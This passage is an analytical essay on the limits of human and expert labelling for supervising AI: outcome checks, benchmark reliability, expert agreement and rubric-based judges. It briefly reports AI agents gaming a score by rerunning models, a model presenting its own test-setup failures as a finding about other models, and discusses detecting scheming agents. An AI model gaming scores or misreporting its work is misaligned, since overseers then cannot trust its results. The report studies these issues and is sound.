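| Those affected may not notice or report it | Did an agent that screens job applications turn down good candidates? | Complaints, audits of a sample |
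| The outcome arrives too late | Is this research direction worth ten years of funding? | Early results, expert opinion |
| Nobody agrees on what the outcome is | Is this joke offensive? | Votes, written guidelines |
| A check exists but measures less than people want | Should a project adopt this change to its code? | Automated tests, with or without a reviewer |

The obstacles call for different remedies. If people don't report what happened to them, a developer can pay someone to ask. Delay is a serious problem for training but less so for testing a judge, since the test can use old questions that now have answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers can then test the model on questions that were open at that point but whose answers they now know.

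More data doesn't help when people disagree about what they are measuring. Suppose a joke offends 30% of readers in one country and 5% in another. Even if both figures are exactly right, the developer still has to decide whose offence counts and how much offence makes a joke offensive. Research taste, the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, is hard to measure for the same reason. In his 2024 talk, Leike asked what good alignment research is and called it a really difficult question. A test of taste can compare a judge with experts' opinions, as the TASTE benchmark does, but it can't check those opinions against an independent fact.

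### Code that passes its tests

Software is the standard example of work that people can check by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In real projects, the people who maintain the code decide whether to accept a change, and they care about more than the tests.

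In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing which changes came from an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even allowing for their own inconsistency. Some of the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

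To measure that inconsistency, the researchers also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. The researchers therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

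The tests seldom failed valid changes. The maintainers looked at some changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of them. But OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change and may fail a different solution that works just as well.

The models had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the work after a first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures probably don't describe current models. But the tests still don't measure whether code is easy to maintain, so training a model to pass them doesn't directly reward maintainable code.

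Measuring the models themselves has become harder too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports this for the abilities that matter most in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. To know how long a task takes, researchers have to pay people to do it. Two attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work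 and could easily cost over a million dollars before anyone tested a model.

People have to judge the results of some of METR's new tasks. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tests like these take up the time of the people who can judge the results.

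Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. One likely reason is that developers can use an automatic check directly as a training reward. If so, models may overtake their labellers first on tasks that a program can check, where labels are least needed. That would give developers some extra time on other tasks, but success on checkable tasks would be a poor guide to how models perform on the rest.

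### Did this trajectory harm a person?

Several of these obstacles arise at once in Leike's example. In an invented case, a clinic uses an agent to manage its appointments. When a scanner breaks down, the agent moves 40 patients to later dates, and one woman has her scan three weeks late. The transcript shows 40 successful changes and 40 confirmation messages.

To find out whether the patient came to harm, someone would have to learn what the scan showed, whether the disease had progressed, and how her treatment went. None of that is in the transcript. They would also have to decide what counts as harm. Three weeks of worry and an unpaid day off work are bad for her, but the clinic might record only medical injuries.

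She may not be the right person to follow, either. If the agent made room by filling slots the clinic keeps free for emergencies, the person harmed could be someone who arrives the following Tuesday and finds no slot left. The transcript has no record of that patient, so a reviewer who followed up all 40 people in it would still miss the harm.

Whether a task has an outcome check also depends on the time limit. A missed emergency shows up within hours, but the effects of a late diagnosis can take years to appear. The clinic will miss most of those effects if it follows its patients for only 30 days, and if it follows them for five years, it will probably have replaced the agent long before it gets the label.

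Whether the agent did well also depends on what its outcome is compared with. A receptionist might have moved the scan by five weeks, and the agent got the woman scanned two weeks sooner than that. But a careful doctor might have noticed that the case was urgent and sent her to another hospital the next day, in which case the agent delayed her scan by almost three weeks. Nobody can observe what would have happened with the receptionist or the doctor, and even knowing all three outcomes wouldn't settle which comparison is fair.

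Random assignment can supply a comparison for groups of people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of research speed, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models for the same programming task. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A large chain of clinics could let an agent handle a random half of its appointments, then compare the health of the two groups of patients.

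Serious harms are usually rare, though, and detecting rare harms requires very large trials. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 patients come to serious harm under ordinary scheduling, and that the agent raises this to 11. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 16 million patients in each group. It would estimate the difference between the two rates but wouldn't identify which patients the agent had harmed, so it couldn't be used to label individual trajectories. Running the trial would also be wrong if there were good reason to think the agent dangerous.

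Waiting for complaints takes much less work, but it can miss harm entirely. Suppose an agent's work harms 200 people. One in ten notices that something went wrong, one in ten of those complains, and the clinic traces half of the complaints back to the agent. Each harmed person then has a 0.5% chance of producing a usable report. There is a 37% chance that the clinic gets no usable reports, in which case the agent would appear to have done no harm.

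Some harms are easy to establish. If an agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, the transcript will probably show it. Developers can also write a program to check every trajectory for something narrower, such as whether the agent moved any appointment marked urgent without permission. That check would catch the woman's case if her appointment was marked urgent, but it would miss the emergency slots unless someone had anticipated them. Simulated clinics put nobody at risk, but their designers have to decide in advance who can get hurt and how.

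An outcome check may not be the right test of how an agent behaved. Suppose an agent ignores an urgent marker and the patient turns out to be healthy. The agent still did something dangerous and should not get a good label for it. For training, it is often more useful to know how risky the action was, given what the agent knew at the time. A single outcome is weak evidence of that risk, so the developer again has to ask someone to judge it.

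### Clear questions and fuzzy ones

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan to have AI agents do the research that would make later, more capable agents safe. Following Leike, it places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but can still be easy to judge. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the picture show one.

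The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their evidence that such tasks exist is mostly historical. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 corrected the mistake, which polling more physicists would not have done.

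The scale combines how clear a question is with whether anyone can find out the answer, but these can vary separately. "Will this patient be alive in five years?" is clear, but nobody can check the answer today. "Is this joke offensive?" is unclear, and collecting a thousand answers this afternoon would not make it clearer. Waiting or measuring more carefully helps only with questions like the one about the patient. The harm question has both problems, because the outcomes are hard to observe and people can disagree about what to compare them with.

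Alignment is, roughly, whether an AI system pursues what people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that nobody can measure it directly in a sufficiently advanced system, because that would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers who want to make models more capable can train one, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again, but alignment researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the real system is itself a fuzzy task.

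Even routine work involves such judgements. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. These choices may each look minor, but together they affect what the experiment shows.

Science has made progress despite bad judgements because people tend to discover their mistakes. Someone builds on a wrong idea, it fails, and they try another. The institute's researchers argue that developers can't rely on this for advanced AI, because a company that wrongly believes its system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. They accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so researchers can still learn from their mistakes. But they doubt that methods tested on models weaker than people will work on stronger ones.

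### Ten papers that share an assumption

Since no single proxy is enough, a company has to combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate of whether its next agent is safe. The institute's researchers focus on whether the agent is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest it isn't. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, they could all be wrong about scheming even if each reports its result accurately.

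For example, suppose the company starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the agent is scheming.

Now suppose all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent would produce the same results as a harmless one. A scheming agent therefore gets the reassuring results at least one tenth as often as a harmless agent does, which gives

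odds that the agent is not scheming ≤ 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 to 1

That leaves at least a 9% chance of scheming, about ninety times the earlier estimate. Another hundred papers that made the same assumption could not bring the estimate below 9%, but one good study that tested the assumption could. The problem is the same as when labellers all miss the same flaw, except that here the papers share the mistake.

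Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for studying a model's internals. Others are much harder to spot, because pieces of evidence can be connected as a group even when no two of them are. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match. From any one of the three facts (the first toss, the second toss, whether they match), you can infer nothing about either of the others, but from any two you can work out the third. A reviewer who compared papers two at a time would miss a connection like this.

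AI agents could make the problem worse. Copies of one model share their training, so they may share mistakes. They can also write papers faster than people can work out how the papers depend on each other. A company could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most. The evidence would then be easier to combine, but the company would have to trust the agent's choice.

### The case for building metrics

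Some parts of alignment can still be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on a project, part of an Anthropic research programme, in which AI agents worked on ten failures with public benchmarks. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which in this study meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The researchers chose these failures partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, to determine whether a fix had worked.

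Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

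A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get a share of 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven, so they could not do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single share of zero makes the whole score zero.

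The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Several different proxies evidently worked much better than one, as we would expect from the argument about shared assumptions.

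The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and take the result as a reason to divide the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

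In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training, and raised its score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Some agents cheated. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor's results don't measure how many cases it missed.

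The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check for side effects could reliably detect only large drops. With about 200 test questions, a score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to count. The winning methods lowered scores on following instructions for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, and still passed.

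Chen and colleagues cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call their benchmarks proxies, and say that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis, and much depends on how many dangerous failures people can identify and build benchmarks for in time. New failures won't have a benchmark yet, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

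Someone also has to check that a benchmark measures the right thing. The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate before accepting it. This serves the same purpose as vetting the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a few dozen examples can't define "deception" as precisely as a definition in Mathlib specifies a theorem. The scores also don't all come from fixed rules. For some benchmarks a model judge grades the answers, and for others the scorer grades the transcript of a longer exchange. Grading a transcript can detect that a model gave away someone's address, but not what happened to that person afterwards.

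## How far paid experts agree, and what their labels cost

Where no outcome check exists, developers usually rely on agreement. They put the same question to several experts, and if most give the same answer, they treat it as correct. Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

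chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of questions (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). Fairly good judges can therefore have a rather low agreement rate, since two people who only guess agree half the time. But the experts would also agree on 68% of questions if each were right only 20% of the time. A developer who knows only the agreement rate can work out how far the experts' accuracy is from guessing, but not whether it is better or worse.

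Low agreement between experts is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. When two experts give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 47% of questions, their average accuracy can't be above 76.5%, however their mistakes are related. High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because experts can share the same mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the aether.

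*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert judgement deserves trust only if the field is regular enough to learn and the experts have had long practice with feedback. A radiologist who later learns the biopsy result meets both conditions. Someone who judges whether a safety method will work on AI systems that don't exist yet has had very little feedback. On tasks without an outcome check, then, a developer lacks the feedback needed to score the experts, who needed that same feedback to learn.

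Agreement can also rise much faster than accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 1,000 texts from five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, which experts had already labelled. Groups of three models labelled each text, read one another's reasons and labelled it again. After at most two rounds, they agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets. Their accuracy also improved. But when one model had started with the right label, the group still often settled on a wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether right or wrong, and the other models sometimes gave up correct labels.

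### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, the most detailed recent study of expert agreement on a fuzzy task, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. They started with 93 proposals by full-time researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them. They then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. One question describes a team whose defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI reads) look strong in tests, while new attacks keep getting through in practice. Claude then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

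Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They also rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers took each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers from different pairs, so nobody could raise the figure by persuading their partner.

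| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The study's main result is a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgements before discussion and the second covers only confident judgements after it. Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall, though it may have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements were sound. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Agreement among confident judgements was already 59% before discussion, and the rise from there to 68% could be due to chance.

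A model sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of each disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, and doubt about how well a proposal answered its question caused 5%. More time or clearer instructions would probably remove many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle those. In 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle. The remaining 19% had other causes.

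The task was also harder than telling good research from bad, because many of the proposals were probably of similar quality. One model wrote them all, and they had passed several rounds of selection before anyone scored them. When Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, agreement on proposals for the same question rose to 83%, but fewer than 20 pairs were left.

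The final benchmark includes only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Most of these pairs compare proposals for different questions. The benchmark also limits each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and each pair's label is the confident researcher's preference.

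Baig and colleagues estimated how well another researcher would do by taking a score for each proposal from someone in the opposite pair and checking whether the higher score matched the label. It matched 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

If the researchers' mistakes are independent, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. Shared mistakes would lower a better judge's score further. For example, if all ten researchers favoured a fashionable technique that doesn't work, a model that correctly rated proposals using it lower would lose a point on every pair where the technique mattered.

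No model has come close to that problem. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models scored about the same as guessing. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers had talked to each other and the models judged alone.

Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its 60% overall score come from the same runs, it scored only about 23% on the 18, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to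 25 points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The lowest score by any model was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs that may be luck. A much lower score would mean the model consistently prefers what these researchers like less, and nobody could tell from the benchmark whether the model or the researchers were right.

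TASTE therefore suggests that experts supply weak labels when judging research, even before any model catches up with them. It gives little support to the idea that models have overtaken the experts at this task.

### An hour for each label

The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing for every five questions, or half an hour per question. The total is

45 questions × 4 researchers × 0.5 hours = 90 hours

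That is roughly one expert hour for each of the 92 pairs, not counting the time spent recruiting the researchers, writing the instructions or producing the proposals. Yet each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, and the proposals describe projects of up to four months. A funder would normally take longer. It is unclear whether spending five hours per proposal would produce much better agreement, which matters for Shlegeris's suggestion that developers buy fewer labels and spend more on each.

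The bill is small. At $100 an hour, 90 hours cost $9,000. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives $500 an hour as the top rate for an oncologist's labels, which would bring the total to $45,000, or about $490 per pair.

With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing that to two points would take 25 times as many pairs, or 2,300 pairs and 2,250 hours. That is nearly six weeks of full-time work for ten researchers. An AI company could easily pay for it, but the researchers would lose that time for their own research.

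Training would need far more labels. At the same rate, 100,000 labels would take about 98,000 hours. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that roughly 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, so the labelling would occupy all of them for about a month. Another researcher would still disagree with nearly a quarter of the labels.

### Questions that were supposed to have answers

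Experts disagree even about questions with a definite answer. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field, who had or were working towards a doctorate, got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes the specialists recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%, and a system based on GPT-4 scored 39%.

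The gap between 34% and 65% made the benchmark suitable for a sandwiching experiment, because the specialists were clearly better than both the other participants and the model. But in September 2024, less than a year later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten specialists with doctorates on the benchmark's hardest subset.

Benchmark makers responded with harder questions, such as the 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 with contributions from nearly a thousand specialists. That July, the research lab FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research and estimated that the literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms and which is probably neither a gas nor inert. The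 benchmark's reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The benchmark's makers later commissioned their own check and estimated expert disagreement in these subjects at about 18%.

The way the makers chose questions probably added to the errors. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing when the answer key is wrong. For example, if specialists submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and models answer 90% of the sound ones correctly, the models will fail about 9.5 sound questions and all five faulty ones. About 34% of the accepted questions will then have wrong keys. As models improve, wrong keys will account for a growing share of the questions they appear to fail.

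### Can experts still improve on the models?

Exams show whether experts know more than a model. For supervision, it matters more whether they can recognise or correct faults in its work.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, provides some of the clearest evidence that experts may lose the ability to improve AI answers. For that study, 262 physicians wrote grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. In a separate experiment, physicians tried to improve answers from AI models. They improved the answers from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models.

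Within about seven months, paying a physician to edit the model's answer had stopped raising its score. The physicians may still have had something left to correct, because a model graded the results using the physicians' criteria, and an improvement counted only if some criterion covered it. The result also concerns rewriting good answers, which is a different task from noticing dangerous ones.

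Experts seem to agree more when they judge finished work. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. At release, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

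The choice of tasks greatly affects such figures. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their alternative has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and they needed 14 outside data suppliers to make them.

Human judges still find most AI work on complete freelance projects inadequate. The Remote Labor Index covers jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators rated Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best model's rate was 2.5% when the index began.

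Epoch AI has tried the same with its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of those results if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who didn't check the settings could easily have believed.

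*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models rated their own output above better work by people, so Epoch could not have used them as judges in place of its staff.

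This is strong evidence that expert labels were still worth buying in late 2026, because people could separate two models that scored about the same on benchmarks. Epoch's staff had an advantage, though, because they were applying their own standards, some of which may be house style. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones where people can see faults, and the average will understate how much routine work no longer needs experts.

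### What companies pay for

Leike claims that at some point developers cannot buy better labels at any price. In 2025 the market had not reached that point, or at least its customers didn't think it had. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers and had about 30,000 contractors, said that October that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys roughly 17,600 hours of work, enough for nearly 200 studies the size of TASTE every day. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which also supplies human data, took in more than $1 billion in 2024.

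Some of this money pays specialists for work other than labelling, such as writing example answers, inventing tasks and helping to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year. Many of them include automatic checks, so some of the spending may reduce the need for human verdicts.

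High prices are ambiguous evidence too. The people who compared Atari clips in 2017 needed no training, whereas developers now look for doctors, lawyers and scientists. We would expect this change if generalists could no longer judge the outputs well but specialists still could. But a developer might also pay more for a label because its competitors want the same specialists. Separating the two explanations would take the kind of measurement Shlegeris suggests, with different amounts spent on labels for the same outputs.

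The supply of experts differs greatly between fields. There are millions of doctors, so a company that wants more medical labels can get them by paying more. Paying more soon stops working when the company needs people who understand how a new kind of agent might evade monitoring, because that experience takes years to acquire and the agents are new. TASTE's researchers had at most four years of this experience.

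Buyers also can't be sure that a person produced what they paid for. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. The workers were low-paid generalists writing text when chatbots were just starting to spread, so the figure can't be applied to specialists who choose between two answers. But specialists face a similar temptation to use a model, especially when the material is hard.

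When labellers copy a model's answers, they lower the quality of the labels and also inflate that model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and honest labellers on 85%, with independent mistakes. The model then agrees with the labels 64% of the time. If the labellers copy that model's answer on 40% of the questions, agreement rises to 78%. The model appears to have improved by 14 points, and the apparent gain is largest on the questions that labellers found too hard to answer themselves.

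### Writing the rules instead of the labels

Experts can write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for a model judge to apply, so they don't have to read every output. They can also label a small sample, which engineers use to adjust the judge until its verdicts match the experts'. An expert who spends an hour on a criterion may influence a million labels. For HealthBench, physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, and a model did the grading.

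Goldfarb and colleagues describe how the company Forum AI does this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts go through actual AI answers and explain what they notice and why. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, and other experts use these to label a test set. When the experts keep disagreeing, Forum AI rewrites the standard. Engineers then adjust the model judge, but are no longer allowed to change the standards to suit it.

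The study measures agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each flag 10% of answers and disagree on 10%. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would make them disagree on only 18%, so α is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44. Forum AI's minimum was 0.67. The study reports an F1 score for the judge, which combines the share of the judge's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The maximum F1 score is also 1.

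| What the experts and the judge assessed | Agreement between two experts (α) | Judge against the experts' agreed labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, from six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for questions on which people often disagree, and the company tested its own method on items it had held back from calibration. Part of the agreement comes from the rules. Forum AI's standards specify, for example, that publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, do not count as state-controlled. Two experts who privately disagree about the BBC will therefore give it the same label. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another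 equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

Forum AI also compared its judge with two coding agents that had to invent a way of rating sources from a short description and some examples. The judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, on another measure of agreement beyond chance, against 0.30 for OpenAI's Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The agents had neither the written standards nor any expert labels, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Even with both, the judge's ratings of how well whole answers were sourced had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

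*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests that much of a model's success at grading comes from the written standards it is given. The study compared five ways of getting a model to grade open-ended work. The simplest, giving the model the complete rubric and asking for a score, did best overall. More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into many small criteria, generally did worse. RAND's models received rubrics that people had already written, while Forum AI's coding agents had to make up their own. This difference may explain why RAND's result seems to conflict with Forum AI's finding that a capable model is not enough.

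RAND also compared its best AI grader, which used GPT-4.1, with people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants graded answers about biology. The model's average error, measured against experts' grades, was 3 percentage points smaller than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points smaller on the biology answers, though the biology difference could be chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the model's grading cost less than a thousandth as much.

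That is a strong case for replacing generalist graders but a much weaker one for replacing experts, because the experts' grades were treated as correct throughout. The work was also easy to supervise. Students in sixth to twelfth grade wrote the essays, and a small model, Mistral-7B, produced the biology answers. Judges tend to miss more errors in the work of stronger models, so the same grader might do worse on answers from a current model. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check an automatic grader against domain experts before using it.

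A rubric works best when experts can say in advance what they will look for. In TASTE, most models did no better than chance even with the researchers' own rubric, which may be what happens when experts can't do this. If a rubric contains a wrong criterion, the mistake affects every output to which that criterion applies.

Checking whether the judge is reliable also takes expert labels. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, is meant to reduce the number needed. Suppose a developer has thousands of medical summaries and can afford expert scores for 100. Developers usually pick the 100 at random. Metric Match instead draws 20 random sets of 100 and has several other models score the whole collection. It measures how closely the judge agrees with those models overall, then sends the experts the set whose level of agreement is closest to the overall level.

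Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7%, and matched the precision of random selection with 32.5% fewer expert labels. In a medical example it saved $1,041.67. The method depends on sets that are typical by the other models' scores also being typical for human experts. If all the models overlook the same kind of error, the chosen set may contain few examples of it. Even when the method works, a developer who would have needed 300 expert labels still needs about 200. That reduction is smaller than the factor of two in Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a different estimate.

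## Experiments in which people judge answers they cannot fully check

Researchers can study how people judge work that is beyond them before superhuman models exist. They take questions whose answers they already know and give them to people who lack the time or knowledge to answer reliably. Some participants work alone and others get help, such as advice from a model. The participants are in much the same position as a labeller who can no longer reliably check a model's answers, except that the researchers can mark the participants' verdicts against an answer key to see how often they were right.

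The help often comes from a model that is better at the task than the participants, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose people alone get 55% of two-choice questions right, a model gets 75%, and people who consult the model get 70%. The model has helped them, but they would have scored higher by copying all its answers. To improve on the model, they have to catch its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. If the model is right a share m of the time, and the judge overrules a share r of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, then

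judge's accuracy = m × (1 − r) + (1 − m) × c

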